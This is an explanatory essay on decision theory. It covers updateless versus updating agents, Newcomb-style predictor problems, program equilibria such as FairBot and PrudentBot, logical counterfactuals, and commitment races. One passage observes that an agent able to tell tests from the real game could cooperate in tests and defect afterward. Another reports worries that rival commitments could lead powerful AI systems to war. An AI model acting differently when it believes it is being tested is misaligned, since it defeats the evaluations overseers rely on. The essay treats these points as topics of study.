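Some people have tried to settle the dispute by saying that updating is the right way to evaluate acts and updatelessness is the right way to evaluate policies. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* similarly treats the controversial advice as something like "cooperating with your past self". The recommendations stay the same, but they no longer have to come from a theory of which act is best.

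Demski rejects this truce in a recent essay. He argues that a decision problem should include how the agent came to be in it. In one example, a predictor fills the large transparent box only for people who would leave the small one even if they saw the large one empty. If the predictor is perfect, such people never see an empty box, so nobody can fault them for a loss they would suffer there. Demski would compare decision theories by their average earnings over the whole problem, and by that measure taking one box wins. He concedes that an updateless agent has the disadvantage of needing a prior, while evidential decision theory needs only the agent's current beliefs and causal decision theory needs those and some causal information.

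Schwarz would presumably answer that averaging over a whole problem is how someone designing an agent would evaluate it. He also objects that FDT requires the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood, namely that its decision theory gives an output it doesn't give, and that nobody has a good account of how to do this.

### Updating on calculations but not on observations

Many people who find Schwarz's position too strict still think an agent should treat a proof differently from a coin toss. They would have the agent choose a policy for its observations but take every completed calculation as settled.

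The table compares three agents in problems described above. The last column assumes that Drescher's predictor responds to the agent's policy.

| What the agent has learned | Updates on everything | Updates on calculations only | Updates on neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mugger's coin went against it | refuses | pays | pays |
| The mugger's digit of pi went against it | refuses | refuses | pays |
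| Its own card is low, in Alice's game | shows it | hides it | hides it |
| What Drescher's predictor predicted | both boxes, $1,000 | both boxes, $1,000 | one box, $1,000,000 |

Proof-based UDT is the middle agent. It chooses a policy for its observations but acts on whatever it proves. It writes 1 in the number game, so anyone who takes the middle view has to accept its losses there.

One reader defended the middle view in the discussion of a 2024 post by Soto, mainly because such an agent is never discouraged from thinking clearly. An agent that updates on calculations can drop a commitment once it works out that the commitment was foolish, while an agent that is updateless about logic may hold to it, even if it made the commitment with hardly any thought. The reader added that the middle view still allows cooperation in the Newcomb-like problems common in the real world. It does badly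 if people often meet muggers who use digits of pi, but the reader could see no reason to expect that, and the problems with updatelessness about logic seemed worse in any case.

I doubt that the point about clear thinking fully holds. An agent that updates on calculations would gain $999,000 from Drescher's predictor if it could show that it was unable to simulate the predictor, so it has a strong incentive to think less. Yudkowsky's updateless agent doesn't have that incentive, because it can finish the simulation and still take one box. The middle view does avoid the danger of sticking to a policy after discovering that it is bad.

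Soto replied that muggings with digits of pi may be rare, but bargaining can put agents in equivalent positions. The reader asked for an example of updatelessness about logic helping a bargainer, since Soto's own examples seemed to show that it does harm. The number game is such an example, provided the human responds to the agent's policy. Soto also doubted that other agents would give up the gains from exploiting an opponent that updates on calculations, though he would give them up himself if he were sure that all the others would. He added that the line between calculation and observation may not be sharp.

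Demski came to a similar view in 2019, although he had long treated UDT as the ideal. Being updateless still seemed wise to him for empirical uncertainty, but it no longer seemed to make sense for logical uncertainty. He argued that players need to learn about each other before they can coordinate, even if only by reasoning, and that an agent that fixes its policy before doing so is "going in blind". He was uncomfortable with this conclusion because he felt there should be no clean division between the two kinds of uncertainty.

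One of his illustrations is FairBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P is provable, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates and P is true. The programs' proof system can prove this implication, □P → P, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P.

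FairBot depends entirely on proofs about its opponent, which supports Demski's point that agents need to reason about each other. But FairBot doesn't *update* on those proofs. An agent that did would treat its opponent's cooperation as settled, defect, and collect 3 instead of 2. The example therefore fits an agent whose policy uses proofs at least as well as one that makes the best reply to them.

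Demski's recent essay is mostly a defence of UDT, but it also suggests a different basis for updating on some facts. An agent might be unsure what it should care about, and it could update on facts that bear on that question. If it cares only about the world it actually lives in, how the mugger's coin landed is one of those facts, and the agent may refuse to pay. An agent would update on everything if every fact mattered in this way, and would be fully updateless if it was sure what it cared about. Whether a fact is logical or empirical makes no difference. Demski says he has not fully worked out the idea.

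### Buying a commitment in advance

An agent that updates can avoid some of its losses by committing in advance, as the argument from reflective stability implies. If its opponent will know about the commitment, the agent should pay up to $999,000 to make one before meeting Drescher's predictor and up to $4 before playing the number game.

Schwarz agrees that it is clearly worthwhile for someone who knows about the problem before the prediction to bind themselves to take one box. But in his view this doesn't show that taking one box is a rational decision, because an agent that has bound itself makes no decision when the boxes arrive and "blindly" carries out what it decided earlier.

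An agent that uses causal decision theory also has to make the commitment early enough for it to cause the prediction. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) mentions a demon that bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. At any later time, causal decision theory still recommends taking both boxes, because no commitment the agent makes then can affect that DNA.

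The agent must also know what to commit to. In his exchange with the reader, Soto objected that the agent would have to choose its commitment before it had thought much, and might choose badly. The reader granted that binding was only a stopgap and accepted losing some value. An updateless agent has the same problem with its early beliefs, but it doesn't need a contract, a witness or any warning of the game.

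### Thinking that one might be the prediction

Cooper and colleagues explore a way for a causal agent to take one box without binding itself. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. In the simulation its choice *causes* the predictor to fill or empty the box. With probability q of being simulated, taking one box is better than taking both by

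q · $1,000,000 − (1 − q) · $1,000

At q = 0.5 this comes to $499,500. Even a slight suspicion is enough to make taking one box better, because q only has to exceed 1 in 1,001.

The right value of q is harder to find when the predictor makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that simulates the agent if a coin lands tails and otherwise decides at random whether to fill the box, so it is right 75 percent of the time. Before the game, the expected value of taking one box is $750,000 and that of taking both is $251,000, a difference of $499,000. The agent chooses once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with one of those two choices made in the simulation.

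Halfers keep the probability of heads at one half, which makes the chance of being the simulation 1/4. Thirders count the agent's possible positions and put that chance at 1/3. The formula then gives taking one box an advantage of $249,250 for halfers and about $332,667 for thirders. Multiplying the thirders' unrounded figure by 1.5, the average number of choices, gives exactly $499,000, the advantage calculated in advance. This is why a causal agent that reasons like a thirder can endorse the policy that looked best in advance.

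Evidential decision theory needs a different rule. A commenter on *CDT EDT UDT* shows this with a driver who passes two identical exits and can't remember whether the current one is the first. In the usual version, leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4 and driving on pays 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff before setting out is

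4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3. On the road, an evidential driver can divide the probability of each possible journey equally among the exits reached on it. A journey that reaches both exits then counts as two halves with the same payoff. The halves add up to the original sum, so the driver again picks 2/3.

Cooper and colleagues extend their approach to predictors that run no simulations. They suggest that if something is bound to do whatever the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as an exact copy. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who chooses twice but is put to sleep in between and can't remember her first choice. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. The same formula would result if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times before each choice,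 followed the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. Her two choices would take six simulations, so Dorothea can assign probability 6/7 to being a simulation and 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

In the problems they cover, a causal agent can endorse the policy that is best as judged in advance, though it may also be able to endorse others. All their methods require the other party's behaviour to change continuously with the agent's policy. Demski's predictor that fills the box only when the probability of one-boxing reaches 95 percent violates this condition.

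Agent Simulates Predictor presents a more basic difficulty, because the agent can see that the predictor never had time to run it. Suppose the predictor stops after N steps and the agent needs more than N steps to simulate the predictor. A copy of the agent inside the predictor could never finish that simulation, so an agent that has finished it knows that it is not such a copy. It could have been unsure of this only before it had the proof.

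Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might still identify with the prediction because the two are bound to match. Even then, it can't believe that it is about to fill the box, because it has already proved that the prediction is "both boxes", which leaves the box empty. An agent looking at transparent boxes has more reason for doubt, because a predictor could show a simulated agent a false picture of an empty box. A valid proof would be just as valid inside a simulation, so it leaves no such doubt unless the predictor has tampered with the agent's reasoning.

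## Does the opponent's behaviour depend on the agent's policy?

Once the agent has simulated Drescher's predictor, nothing it does can change the prediction. People who think it should take both boxes sometimes compare the predictor to a rock. If somebody painted "both boxes" on a rock, put it in the predictor's place and left the opaque box empty because of the paint, an agent that took one box would forgo $1,000. Similarly, a human who is certain to write 9 in the number game is like a rock with a 9 on it, and nobody can get more than $1 by playing against that human.

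Updateless agents are supposed to end up richer in these problems. People who make this objection say that's because the rules put an empty box in front of agents that update and a full box in front of agents that don't. In their view, the two kinds of agent are in different situations, so comparing their winnings doesn't show what an agent with an empty box should do.

The reply is that the predictor reaches its prediction by reasoning about the agent. It expects the agent to take both boxes because the agent will work out the prediction and then choose the best response to it. If the agent had a different policy, the same reasoning could lead to a different prediction, whereas the paint on the rock would be the same for any agent.

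A predictor can respond in this way even if it is much slower than the agent. If the agent decides early to take one box, using a simple rule that its later calculations can't overturn, the predictor only has to understand that rule. A fast agent could also simulate the predictor and do the opposite of whatever it predicted, making every prediction wrong, but it has no reason to do that here.

For example, suppose an agent plays many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a predictor that sees the agent's state at the start of each round and tries to run its program. The predictor can do this only if the agent's calculations in that round are small enough. If they are too large, the predictor expects the agent to defect. Either way, the predictor makes the move it expects from the agent. The agent can learn from experience that the predictor cooperates whenever the agent cooperates and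 keeps its calculations small. The agent then gets a payoff of 2 per round instead of 1, although it could have computed far more than the predictor.

### How likely does a response have to be?

An agent is often unsure whether its opponent is a rock. The threshold below follows from the payoffs of the number game and doesn't come from the literature. Suppose that with probability p the human bases their number on the agent's policy, writing 5 if the agent insists on 5 and 9 if the agent gives way. Otherwise the human writes 9 whatever the policy is.

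- An agent that insists on 5 gets $5 from a human who matches and nothing from one who doesn't, an average of 5p dollars.
- An agent that gives way always faces a 9, writes 1 and gets $1.

Insisting is better when 5p > 1, or p > 1/5. If one human in four responds to the policy, insisting earns $1.25 on average. If only one in ten does, it earns 50 cents on average, and the agent should give way.

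A milder policy lowers the threshold. Suppose the agent answers a 9 with 1 half the time and with 5 the other half, and always answers 6, 7 or 8 with 5. A human who writes 9 gets $4.50 on average, so a human who knows the policy and wants the highest average still writes 5. The agent gets 5p + 0.5(1 − p) dollars on average, which is more than $1 when p exceeds 1/9.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the threshold is far lower. Suppose the predictor fills the box with probability p if the agent's policy is to take one box, and leaves it empty if the policy is to take both. The first policy earns p × $1,000,000 on average and the second earns $1,000, so taking one box is better if p exceeds one in a thousand.

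In all these calculations, p is the agent's estimate *before* it simulates its opponent. An agent that always insists and then proves that the human writes 9 has learned that this human is one of the rocks. Giving way would now earn it $1 instead of nothing. The objection is right about this human, but always insisting may still have been the better policy across all the humans the agent could have met.

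The estimate also depends on what the human can find out about the agent. In Soares and Fallenstein's story, the human has heard only that the agent predicts well, which could also be true of an agent that insists on 5. A human who can't tell these agents apart will write the same number for both, so p is 0.

### Is the problem fair?

Another response to the agent's losses is to call the problem unfair. No way of deciding can do well in every problem, because someone could design a problem that punishes everyone except "alphabetical decision theorists", who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Supporters of functional decision theory think Newcomb's problem is fair, because the predictor's action depends only on what the agent will choose, not on how it chooses.

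*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* asks whether this defence covers Drescher's version. In that version, the agent's way of thinking does seem to matter, because a slow predictor may be able to predict only fairly simple agents. Two agents that would both take one box could get different amounts because one is harder to predict.

In the discussion, Slepnev agreed that the problem doesn't seem fair in spirit. He had found three basically equivalent ways to define a class of fair problems for UDT: games with a single player, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in the logic of provability. Drescher's problem fits none of them, and Slepnev hadn't found any definition that works for ordinary programs.

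Dai saw little point in a definition that excludes the problem. Dai, who claims to have invented the number game that Soares and Fallenstein credit to Slepnev, said that Drescher's problem was meant to capture something about real bargaining. Dai argued that if one theory did well in problems like this and another did well everywhere else, an agent could work out which kind of problem it faced and use the right theory. The questioner suspected that doing well in such problems would mean doing badly in others. Dai's argument also assumes that the agent can identify the problem before doing any thinking that harms it, which isn't always possible.

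Another participant suggested a version that does look fair. The agent and the predictor face a long series of these problems, and both know what happened in the earlier ones. The predictor is a logical inductor, so it will eventually learn any regular policy from the agent's past choices, whatever the agent's code looks like, and only the policy then matters. For an agent with a long record, this answers the complaint about code, but an agent that plays once still needs some other way to make its policy clear to the predictor.

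Even in an unfair problem, the agent has to choose, and it does better with a policy that gets the box filled. The unfairness is at most a reason not to blame a decision theory for the agent's loss.

### Programs that cooperate because of a proof

Theorems about programs that read each other's code give the clearest cases of an opponent whose move depends on the agent's policy. In these theorems, two people each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma, and each program receives the other's code. The pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither person could do better by changing only their own program.

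The oldest cooperative example is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two researchers invented it independently in the 1980s. One wrote it in BASIC and the other defined it in mathematical logic, so the two versions would have defected against each other, as LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*.

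FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate, so it doesn't need an exact match. No opponent can exploit it, because PA proves only true statements and so never proves that a defector cooperates.

Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits this result to Slepnev. The result holds even if different people wrote the two programs in different languages.

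A program that proves what its opponent will do and makes the best reply always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the best reply to either move. If this program replaces one of the two FairBots, the remaining FairBot finds no proof that the program cooperates, because none exists, and defects too. Each player gets 1, whereas two FairBots would get 2 each. With strong enough axioms, the program can correctly prove that FairBot defects, and defecting is the best reply to that, since cooperating would get it 0. But FairBot defects only because it is facing a program that chooses its move this way.

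FairBot therefore responds to its opponent, unlike a rock, even though its move is a logical fact that a strong enough opponent can prove. This makes it a counterexample to the rock objection, which assumes that an opponent the agent can fully compute cannot be responding to the agent.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) describes two FairBots that run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. Neither printout affects the other, so someone reasoning causally might say that the second FairBot should print "defect" and get a payoff of 3. Critch replies that no program can ever defect while FairBot cooperates with it, so the outcome with that payoff is logically impossible.

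Someone who favours updating can accept these theorems as advice for programmers, because the players in a program equilibrium are the people who submit the programs. Schwarz already agrees that an engineer might design an agent that takes one box. The theorems show that the choice of program can change what can be proved about the opponent's move, but not that a running program should ignore such a proof once it has found one.

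### A policy that still exploits some proofs

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. This earns FairBot 2, when defecting would have earned it 3. CooperateBot's behaviour doesn't depend on FairBot's policy, so FairBot gains nothing by cooperating.

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to correct this. It cooperates only if it finds both of these proofs:

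- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs it because FairBot defects against DefectBot only after failing to find a proof. PA can't show that the search fails, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, but PA+1 can.

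The table gives what each program on the left gets from each opponent, with the same payoffs as before.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always makes the best reply** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other two against every opponent here. It proves that CooperateBot will cooperate and then defects against it, as an agent that updates would. So an agent can follow a good policy and still exploit a proof about its opponent when the opponent's move doesn't depend on whether the agent cooperates.

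The second check is essential. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can't cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it searches only for proofs about how its opponent plays against it. FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with such a program, so it has to make the same move against both. To tell them apart, it must check how the opponent plays against another program. A proof of the opponent's move alone therefore doesn't show whether that move depends on the agent.

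LaVictoire and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with a joke about the common cold. Someone with a cold would rather stay at home and not infect anyone. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but almost certainly won't. This is technically a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by going out and infecting friends. They add that if viruses could predict their hosts' behaviour and mutate accordingly, one might well negotiate with them.

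Even PrudentBot's check can be misleading. A program called JustBot cooperates with anyone who provably cooperates with FairBot. It defects against DefectBot, so it passes the check and PrudentBot cooperates with it. But JustBot's choice doesn't depend on how its opponent treats JustBot, so a program written to cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot would get 3 against it.

No program is best against every opponent, because for any program somebody can write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues don't expect anyone to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they have no formal argument for ignoring it. The claim that PrudentBot has a good policy therefore depends on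 a guess about which opponents it will face.

### Programs with limited time

FairBot and PrudentBot search through proofs of every length, which no computer could do. Critch gave FairBot a limit of k characters per proof. Two such programs cooperate with each other if k is large enough, though it may seem that each would reach the limit without finding a proof about the other, and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got the answer wrong or gave an invalid argument for it.

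The result uses a version of Löb's theorem for short proofs. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let □_n mean "there is a proof of at most n characters". Suppose the proof system can show, for every k, that

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

where f(k) is a limit on proof length. If f grows fast enough, the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. In an efficient proof system, growing faster than the logarithm of k is enough. With f(k) = k and p(k) as "FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself", the condition holds because of how FairBot works. Critch extends this to programs with different code and different limits, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

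Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) observe in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that the bounded FairBot, which they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperates only with programs that cooperate *legibly*. If an opponent is made of "spaghetti code" and DUPOC can't prove within its limit that the opponent will cooperate, DUPOC defects, even if the opponent would have cooperated. The limit applies to the length of the proof, not to the opponent's running time, so a slow opponent can still be legible. A program could commit to cooperating in its first few lines and then calculate for a year, and a short proof might still establish that it will cooperate.

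Finding the proof can take far longer than writing it down. Searching through strings in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But Critch and colleagues note that if both programs tried the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second.

An opponent may also respond to the agent's code in a surprising way. CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CUPODs with high limits defect against each other, because each finds a proof that the other will defect, even though CUPOD sounds more generous than DUPOC. How DUPOC and CUPOD play against each other was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved it for their proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns one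 program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates. They checked the result in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

PrudentBot is harder to turn into a bounded program. In 2014 Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to bounded programs with the right limits, but in 2022 Critch and colleagues found it unclear whether existing logic was enough. Duclaux and colleagues explain one obstacle. PrudentBot has to prove that another program's search fails, and such a proof may be longer than any the search covered. The unbounded PrudentBot solves this by moving to PA+1. A bounded version could allow longer proofs in its second check, but nobody knows in general how much longer they would have to be.

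### Opponents that see only part of the code

Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. One of their theorems shows when reading code makes no difference. If each player can switch to a program that makes any move they like in the situation they face, without changing what the opponent sees, then program equilibria in which nobody randomises have the same outcomes as the ordinary game's equilibria without randomisation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

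The opponent's behaviour depends on the agent's policy when each program can read all of the other's code, since any change to the policy is then visible. It doesn't when neither program can see anything about the other. An opponent that has only seen the agent's behaviour in tests is an intermediate case. If the agent can tell a test from the real game, it can cooperate in the tests and defect in the real game.

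To see how much transparency helps, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones became more common. When the programs could read each other's full code, every population they tried ended in full cooperation. Programs with less information generally cooperated less. The bounded FairBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player used it at least one time in nine in those equilibria.

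Actual programs have been worse at reading each other. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing code was so fragile in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host Daniel Filan recalls a later tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program whose code contained a certain string of characters. He says this doesn't quite make sense, since a program can contain the string and still defect, but he thinks such tricks can be better than nothing for a program with little time.

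The theorems show that an opponent can respond to an agent's policy, but the tournaments are a reason not to assume that a particular opponent does.

### What would follow if the program did something else?

In a program game, "if the agent had a different policy" has a clear meaning, because the opponent can receive a different program. But an agent making a decision is one particular program. If it is deterministic, its output is a logical fact, so every option it will not take is logically impossible. *My intuitions on counterlogical reasoning* uses the term "counterlogical problem" for the question of what would follow if the agent took one of those options.

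Textbook decision theory avoids the difficulty by treating the environment as a function from actions to results. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent inside its environment has no such function, because the environment already contains the agent. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* argues that there is probably no satisfactory account of the logically impossible worlds in which the agent acts differently, since anyone who reasons about them for long enough will reach a contradiction.

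One idea is to replace every occurrence of the agent's program in the opponent's program with the output under consideration. This works for a predictor that runs a copy of the agent. Drescher's predictor never runs one, so there is nothing to replace. Rewriting the predictor as an equivalent program that does contain a copy doesn't help much, because there are too many ways to do this and they can give different answers.

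*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* suggests supposing instead that the agent has different source code. A world where another program is running and takes one box contains no contradiction. The agent could then take logical facts as settled while remaining updateless about its observations. But many programs take one box, and a slow predictor might understand some of them and not others, so the agent would still have to decide which of them to imagine being.

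*Operationalizing FDT* (2026) tries to keep the source code fixed by drawing a causal graph of logical facts. Its main example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver takes somebody stranded in the desert to town only if the driver predicts that they will pay on arrival. The hitchhiker now sees that they are in town. In the graph, an arrow leads from "my algorithm pays" to "I am in town", because the driver's prediction depends on the algorithm.

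To consider an action, the agent removes the arrows that lead into it, sets the action to a chosen value and works out what follows. There are two ways to do this:

1. The agent keeps everything it has observed. It is in town whatever it does, so paying looks like a waste of money.
2. The agent first forgets every fact that lies downstream of its action, including the fact that it is in town. Refusing now leads to being left in the desert, so it pays.

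The two methods agree for physical causes, because an agent decides before it can see the effects of its action. They differ for logical facts, because an agent can learn a consequence of its decision before making it. The second method would also have the agent take one box from Drescher's predictor, provided the prediction is downstream of the agent's choice.

The answer then depends on where the arrows go. *Operationalizing FDT* proposes to infer them from which facts carry information about which others. An agent that already knows all the facts can't do this directly, so it might go back to an earlier state of a logical inductor. Alternatively, it could count two facts as connected if a proof of one makes it easier to prove the other. By that standard, a proof that the agent insists on 5 would help prove what a human writes if the human has thought about the agent's policy, but not if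 the human always writes 9.

In the number game, the agent's number also depends on the human's, which would put a loop in the graph. Separating the agent's policy from its number removes the loop. The policy influences what the human writes, and the policy and the human's number together determine what the agent writes. Part of the proposal's procedure still relies on intuition, and the agent pays a mugger who uses a digit of pi only if it also has some form of commitment. The proposal therefore makes the question of whether the opponent's move depends on the agent more precise, but it doesn't yet give a method for answering it in every case.

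### Finding out in a particular case

An agent that has its opponent's code can often do without the general account, because it can run that code against different policies and see whether the result changes. The agent in Drescher's problem is well placed to do this because its predictor is the slower of the two. It can give the predictor a program that takes one box by a simple early rule, and then one that updates and takes both. If the predictor predicts both boxes each time, its prediction doesn't depend on which of these two policies the agent follows, whereas a change in the prediction would show that it does.

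The test programs should differ only in the policy at issue. JustBot's move depends on how its opponent treats FairBot, not on how its opponent treats JustBot. If the test programs also differed in how they treat FairBot, JustBot's move could wrongly appear to depend on how they treat JustBot. The real opponent must also be able to learn which policy the agent has. Even if a predictor would respond to the right code, that doesn't help an agent whose code it never sees.

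With a human opponent, the evidence would have to come from past games. The share of people who write 5 against agents known to insist and 9 against agents known to give way is an estimate of p, which the agent can compare with 1/5. Without such a record, the agent has to judge what the human knows about it and how carefully they have thought about it.

These tests can show that the predictor would have filled the box for a different policy. Schwarz could accept that and still say that it gives an agent whose box is already empty no reason to leave $1,000 behind. The tests can also create a new problem. If an agent gives way whenever it finds that its opponent is a rock, people who want $9 have a reason to turn themselves into rocks.

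## What happens when both players refuse to update

An agent that insists on $5 in the number game does well against a human who works out its policy and responds to it. But the human can use the same reasoning to insist on $9 before thinking about the agent. If both insist, both get nothing, because each was counting on the other to respond to its demand.

The game of Chicken makes this easier to follow. Each player yields or dares, and the table gives Row's payoff first.

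| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Row dares** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

The best reply to a dare is to yield, so a player who waits to learn the opponent's move never crashes. An opponent who knows this will commit to daring, so the player who waited gets a payoff of 2.

Suppose Row expects a payoff of 2 if it waits. If it commits to daring, Column yields with probability q, and Row averages 4q. Committing therefore looks better when q is above 1/2. If Row puts q at 60 percent, it expects 2.4 from committing. If Column reasons in the same way, both commit and both get 0. Their arithmetic was correct, but each gave a 60 percent chance to the other yielding, which wasn't going to happen.

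The fear of facing a committed opponent makes daring more tempting. If neither player could commit and both chose at the same time, yielding would earn 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q on average, and daring would be better only if q were above 2/3.

### Racing to commit

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can turn into a race. It considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions, so they don't care whether somebody bullied them into their present situation. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone who will probably give in without retaliating, and also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. In Chicken, the first to throw its steering wheel out of the window wins, but they crash if both throw out their wheels before looking at each other.

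Which agent goes first in this sense depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not on which commits earlier. Suppose Column works out on Monday what Row will do and plans around it, and Row commits on Friday without having thought about Column. Row has still gone first, because Column's plan depends on Row's commitment and not the other way round.

An agent can learn too much just by thinking about its opponent. Even a rough guess about the opponent's incentives may lead the agent to conclude that the opponent will dare. The agent's best reply is then to yield, and an opponent who foresees this has a reason to dare. In 2024, Martín Soto imagined an agent that notices halfway through this reasoning where it may be heading, and presses a button that commits it to daring before it can finish.

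A reader objected that deterministic agents can't race, since calculating only reveals what each was always going to do. Soto replied that neither agent knows its own output or its opponent's until it has finished calculating. If an agent believes before then that daring makes the other more likely to yield, it has a reason to dare.

According to *The Commitment Races problem*, becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

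Agents can also clash after committing only to resist bullies. Suppose two agents can share $12, but one of them, the small agent, has no use for more than $6. If they don't agree, both get nothing. Economists have two well-known rules for a fair split here:

- The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each agent $6.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for, which is $4 for the small agent and $8 for the other.

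If the small agent has committed to punish anyone who leaves it less than $6, and the other agent has committed to punish anyone who leaves it less than $8, each regards the other as a bully. Kokotajlo worries that commitments like these could lead powerful AI systems to war.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not foresee the disaster and choose better commitments, because the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to choose well. Each gains by committing before the other, even though both would be better off if they both learned more first.

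Letting both sides commit can also do harm when neither misjudges anything. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies games in which an informed sender advises a receiver, who then acts. In one example, total welfare can be lower when both can commit to payments simultaneously than when only the sender can. The receiver's commitment stays fixed whatever the sender does, so it can make the sender's alternatives unattractive. Each side would be worse off if it alone changed its commitment, so neither has a reason to leave the lower-welfare outcome.

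### Two agents that both want to move first

In 2019, Demski had doubts about logical updatelessness, largely because of this problem. He argued that a UDT agent has an advantage over opponents that update in games like Chicken, because it can bully them or refuse to be bullied. Such an agent prefers to move first in every game, or at least to have the option, because deciding early is always better if one of the choices is to decide later.

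When two such agents meet, each tries to settle its policy before it looks at the other's. Demski compares this to coordinating by writing decisions on slips of paper without peeking, and calls it "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing policies instead of moves doesn't help, because a player in a hurry then has to choose among more options in less time. Chicken has two moves, but a player who will see the opponent's move has four policies, and one who will see the opponent's code has far more.

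A single UDT agent can coordinate with its other possible selves because they share a prior, but two agents with separate histories may not share one. Some moral philosophers ask what rules people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. Demski objects that everyone would have to step behind the same veil, and people who have set aside what they know about each other can't tell whether everyone is behind the same one.

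Chicken has one equilibrium in which Row dares and Column yields, one in which Column dares and Row yields, and one in which both choose at random. The players can know this and still not know which equilibrium to aim for. In most explanations of how players come to agree on one, they play repeatedly, or imagine doing so, and adjust to what happened before. Demski concludes that choosing an equilibrium seems to require learning. But learning can also lead players to a bad equilibrium, because the threat of later punishment in a repeated game can sustain a great many outcomes, including very bad ones.

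He interprets even FairBot as a simple learner. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Logicians can work out what such programs do by imagining a series of rounds. In each round, a statement counts as provable if it was true in every earlier round.

1. In the first round there are no earlier rounds, so "my opponent cooperates" counts as provable, and FairBot cooperates.
2. FairBot keeps cooperating as long as its opponent has cooperated in every round so far.
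3. Once the opponent defects, the statement never counts as provable again, and FairBot defects from then on.

Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Two FairBots cooperate in every round. Against a program that always defects, FairBot cooperates once and then defects forever. The real FairBot program also defects against this opponent.

Demski offers this as an analogy, not a proof, and all the learning in it happens within a policy that never changes.

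FairBot also has an easier task than a player of Chicken, because both players in a prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Chicken, programs that can read each other's code may still crash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows this with a similar game about scheduling a meeting. If each player expects the other to submit a program that yields to "always dare" and dares against everything else, each player's best choice is "always dare", so both submit it and crash.

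Slepnev replied to Demski that no player is best in every multiplayer game, since the best choice depends on who the others are. Demski wanted an account of games as satisfying as the one for a single agent, not a best player. A single agent that is unsure about the world can at least work out which choice is best given its beliefs.

### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet a committed opponent. Suppose he and another player must split $10. He considers $5 each fair, but the other player has committed to demanding $6. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so he would still get $4 most of the time. The other player would get just under 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, so it would have done better to ask for $5, however early it committed.

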